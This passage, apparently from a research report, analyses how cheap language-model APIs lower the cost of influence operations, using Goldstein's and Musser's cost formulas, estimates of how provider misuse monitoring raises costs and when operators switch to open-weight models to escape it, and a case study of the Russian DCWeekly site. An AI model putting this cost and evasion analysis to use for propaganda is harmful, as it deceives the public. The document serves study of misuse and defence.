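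Researchers could describe CopyCop's setup because its operators published articles without checking them and Dougan talked openly, including on television. A more careful and discreet operator would have left much less to find. The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to how many propagandists use open-weight models, and less reliable than the number of closed accounts is for estimating how many use ChatGPT.

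Dougan had denied that his sites were part of a Russian operation, as Recorded Future (2024) noted in its first report on the network in May 2024. A fuller account of his work for Russia and who paid for it came only after somebody hacked his systems, as Bernhard (2026) reported for the German newsroom Correctiv in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“*.

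## Cheap APIs: what automated text costs

With an API, a short program can do the typing and copying that a person has to do in a chat window. The sample request in OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* is a few lines long and contains little more than the customer's key, the name of a model and a message. A programmer can put it in a loop that requests one post for every combination of 1,000 invented people and 20 topics, then saves the 20,000 posts to a file. Writing the loop takes some skill, but a chat model can help with it.

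OpenAI offered ChatGPT only through its web page until 1 March 2023 (The Decoder, 2023). That day it opened the same model to developers through the API, at a tenth of what it charged for its earlier GPT-3.5 models. It also stopped reviewing customers' applications before they went live and relied on automated monitoring instead. OpenAI suggested reserved hardware only to customers using more than about 450 million tokens a day, enough for 4.5 million posts of 100 tokens each. So from March 2023 a propagandist with a programmer and a little money could use the model behind ChatGPT to generate text at scale.

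### How prices fell

Epoch AI has collected the prices of many models. For a million tokens, customers paid:

- $60 for GPT-3 in November 2021;
- $20 for GPT-3 in September 2022, and the same for GPT-3.5 that November;
- $2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ChatGPT model, in March 2023;
- $0.07 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B in October 2024.

The records match the tenfold cut that OpenAI announced, and prices then fell by an even larger factor. The 7-cent Google model scored 1,211 on LM Arena, compared with 1,106 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1,186 for the first GPT-4, which cost $37.50. In under 19 months, the price of text that people liked at least as much as GPT-4's fell more than 500-fold.

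Epoch tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a given level of performance on a test. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch was unsure they would last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another measure, the cost of getting a correct answer, which fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. None of these tests measures how well a model writes propaganda.

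Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), using data up to 2026, found that token prices had fallen about 600-fold since 2020 and that the price of cheap models halved every 1.1 years. That is much slower than Epoch's rates, probably because Epoch's method counts improvements in cheap models as price cuts. If the halving continued from October 2024, the successor to a model that cost 7 cents then would cost about 2 cents in late 2026. This is an extrapolation, but the exact figure hardly matters when prices are this low, as the cost of a post shows.

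### The cost of a usable post

Goldstein and colleagues gave a formula for when a language model saves a propagandist money. It uses five quantities:

- w, the hourly wage;
- L_h, the number of posts a person can write in an hour;
- L_r, the number of generated posts a person can review in an hour;
- c, the cost of generating one post;
- p, the usable share, meaning the proportion of the model's posts that are fit to publish.

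A post written by hand costs w/L_h. A usable post from the model costs

(c + w/L_r) / p.

Each draft costs c to generate and w/L_r to review. If a fifth of the drafts are usable, the operator pays for five drafts on average to get one post, so the formula divides by p.

When c is small enough to ignore, the model is cheaper as long as

L_r/L_h > 1/p.

The comparison doesn't depend on the wage until wages are so low that c becomes significant, because an operation that pays its writers badly can pay its reviewers just as badly. This answers an objection described in CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists?* Some AI researchers have argued that influence operations are already so cheap that models would save nothing.

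Suppose an operator pays a worker $10 an hour, and the worker can either write 10 posts or review 50 drafts from a model in that hour. Writing a post by hand costs $1.00, and reviewing a draft costs 20 cents. If only 20% of the drafts are usable, each usable post costs $1.00, the same as writing it by hand. If 90% are usable, the cost falls to about 22 cents. The table gives the cost of a million posts of 100 tokens each, which would cost $1 million to write by hand.

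| Price per million tokens | With review, 20% usable | With review, 90% usable | Without review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 (September 2022) | $1,010,000 | $224,000 | $2,000 |
| $2 (March 2023) | $1,001,000 | $222,000 | $200 |
| $0.07 (October 2024) | $1,000,000 | $222,000 | $7 |

For an operator who reviews every post, the tenfold price cut of 2023 saves about 0.9 cents per usable post when 20% of the output is usable, and 0.2 cents when 90% is. Raising the usable share from 20% to 90% saves 78 cents, so reliability matters more than price to this operator. An operator who skips review pays only for tokens, so price matters most.

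These figures leave out the prompt, which customers also pay for. Sending a 400-token description of the persona and task with each request would raise the cost of a million unreviewed posts from $200 to $1,000 at the March 2023 price. The fall in price probably made the most difference to private individuals, who in 2022 would have had to spend thousands of dollars on posts that might achieve nothing.

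Skipping review has another drawback that the formula omits. At a usable share of 90%, 100,000 of the million posts are unfit to publish, and some may contain refusals like those that exposed the fox8 botnet. This would be a problem for an operator who had spent months building believable personas, though Goldstein and colleagues thought it might not bother one who only wanted to cause chaos around a topic.

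### Musser's estimates

The example uses invented numbers. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, looked for real ones. Micah Musser, one of the authors of the 2023 report, found few reliable figures, so he set a range for each input and recalculated the results 10,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

- The wage was $1.41 to $9.53 an hour. This came from reporting on the Internet Research Agency, including its job advertisements, and from a Russian journalist who was offered a job at a similar outfit, Cyber Front Z.
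- A worker wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, based on the same kind of reporting. Cyber Front Z expected 200 comments a shift.
- Reviewing was 2 to 10 times as fast as writing. This came from studies of programmers who used AI to complete their code.
- Generating a post cost between 0.06 and 2.4 cents.

On average, a handwritten post cost 44 cents, and a model broke even if 25% of its posts were usable. The 95% interval for that break-even share runs from 12% to 51%, and nearly all of the spread comes from uncertainty about how fast people review the posts. If 75% were usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, or two-thirds of its writing costs, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Some real campaigns were even larger. Musser estimated from Twitter's published data for 2018 to 2021 that operations linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each posted at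 least 15 million tweets, though some of these were already automated.

Musser's model dates from 2023, and the cost of generating text has changed more since then than its other inputs. At 7 cents per million tokens, a post of the length he assumed costs about 0.0003 cents to generate, far below his range. Even if generation were free, his average break-even share would fall only from about 25% to about 20%, because the rest comes from the cost of review.

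The usable share is harder to update. Musser tried values of 85% and 100% for two versions of ChatGPT. He pointed to *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, in which 16 of 18 GPT-3 articles were relevant to the claim they were meant to support. Relevance is a lenient test of usability, and refusals would reduce the share. But even the upper end of his interval for the break-even share is well below 85%, so it still seems safe to conclude that models save money on writing.

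#### What monitoring is worth

Musser also estimated what it costs a propagandist when an API provider watches for misuse. Let λ be the chance that any one draft gets the account banned, and P the cost of getting back in, which he put at half an hour to two hours of work, or $6.84 on average. A usable post then costs

(c + w/L_r + Pλ) / p.

A detection rate of 0.1% adds less than a cent to the cost of each draft. A rate of 4% adds 27 cents, which Musser estimated would be enough to make the propagandist return to writing by hand if 75% of the model's drafts were usable.

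That result assumes the propagandist has no other model to switch to. If an open-weight model is available, the propagandist will switch to it as soon as monitoring costs more than the better model saves. When the open model was 90% as reliable as the monitored one, and both were usable more than half the time, monitoring could add at most $250,000 to a 10-million-post campaign. Musser also gives a figure of $740,000 for two models whose output is usable 75% and 70% of the time, but those models are closer together, so the cost should be lower. His formula and average inputs give roughly $100,000. Open models have since come within months of the best closed ones, so monitoring probably adds less to the cost of writing short posts now than it did in 2023.

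Setting up an open model also costs money, which favours the API for small campaigns. Musser assumed a setup cost of $600, about the price of Alpaca, and found that an open model paid off after roughly 130,000 posts if the API provider detected 0.1% of drafts. This may partly explain why some operators still used ChatGPT in 2026. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million was worthwhile only above about 410 million posts, so he doubted that even states would do it just for propaganda.

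The biggest limitation of these figures is that they cover only the cost of writing. Musser noted that maintaining fake accounts often costs more. At its height in 2016, the Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people and published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Five people working 40 hours a week could have written that many short posts, even at the slowest pace in Musser's range. Some pieces were longer and the count may be incomplete, but the staff must have spent most of their time on something other than writing those pieces.

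Propagandists also may not choose the cheapest method. Musser pointed out that Russian operations made little use of deepfakes for years after the technology existed, and suggested that ease of use might influence propagandists more than capability. If he is right, the formula is more useful for identifying who could save money than for predicting who will adopt a model.

### DCWeekly before and after

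DCWeekly presented itself as an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation, as the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed in December 2023. The operation had switched to a language model while leaving a nearly complete public record of its output, and researchers had downloaded the site's posts before the exposure. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed the 22,889 articles it published from April to November 2023.

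Until 20 September, the site copied articles from a few outlets, mainly the Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT, changing little except the name of the source. From that day the wording was new, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere. One of the first rewritten articles ended with a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other leaked notes described the slant the operator had asked for, such as a cynical tone about NATO and the American government.

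#### Output and topics

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the drop as their baseline to avoid inflating the increase.

They also reported a wider range of topics. They used a statistical method that describes each article as a mixture of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of each mixture,

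H = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ,

where qᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article on a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as the mixture becomes more even. The average went from 0.29 to 0.45.

This number is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures how mixed the topics are within an average article, and a site could cover many more subjects while each article stuck to one. The change in sources is more convincing. The model could translate Russian state media and give a Fox News report the desired slant, so the operator no longer depended on outlets that already wrote in the right tone. The site also ran more about guns and crime in October than in June, even after the researchers controlled for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. They could not tell whether the operator intended this or it was a side effect of using the model.

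#### Persuasion

For the survey, Wack and colleagues showed American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after it. They asked how far respondents agreed with each article's main claim and how credible they found the website. The analysis included 880 respondents. Both sets of articles increased agreement. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but neither that difference nor the difference in credibility was statistically significant. So the site published far more without any detectable loss in quality, although ten articles on one subject are a small sample of each period.

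#### How well the theory fits

The rise in output fits the prediction that language models make text cheaper, but DCWeekly is an awkward test of the formula. The formula compares a language model with a person who writes each post, and before September the site had hardly any writers to replace. Copying an article takes seconds and costs almost nothing. The operator gained text that a search engine could not trace to its source, in a chosen tone and from a wider range of outlets. Musser had warned that his cost model probably understated the gain in quality for operations that rely on copying.

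The leaked notes suggest that nobody checked every article, which puts the site closer to the table's unreviewed column. Wack and colleagues did not know what the operator paid. But if each article took 3,000 tokens, including the original and the rewrite, running all 22,889 through GPT-3.5 Turbo at its March 2023 price would have cost about $137. At March 2022 prices it would have cost about $4,100, which a state-backed operation could also have afforded. The model may also have helped select articles, since several leaked notes include importance scores for source articles. If a model can choose and check text as well as write it, the largest term in the formula, the reviewer's wage, also starts to shrink.

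Data from one site cannot establish that the model caused the increase. The operator might have hired staff or received more money at the same time, and the study had no comparison with a similar site that went without AI over the same ten weeks. It also measured DCWeekly's output but not its readership. Near-identical sites appeared quickly after the exposure, which Wack and colleagues took as further evidence that AI had made the work easier. That is plausible, but DCWeekly ran on a commercial web template, which anyone can reuse without a language model.
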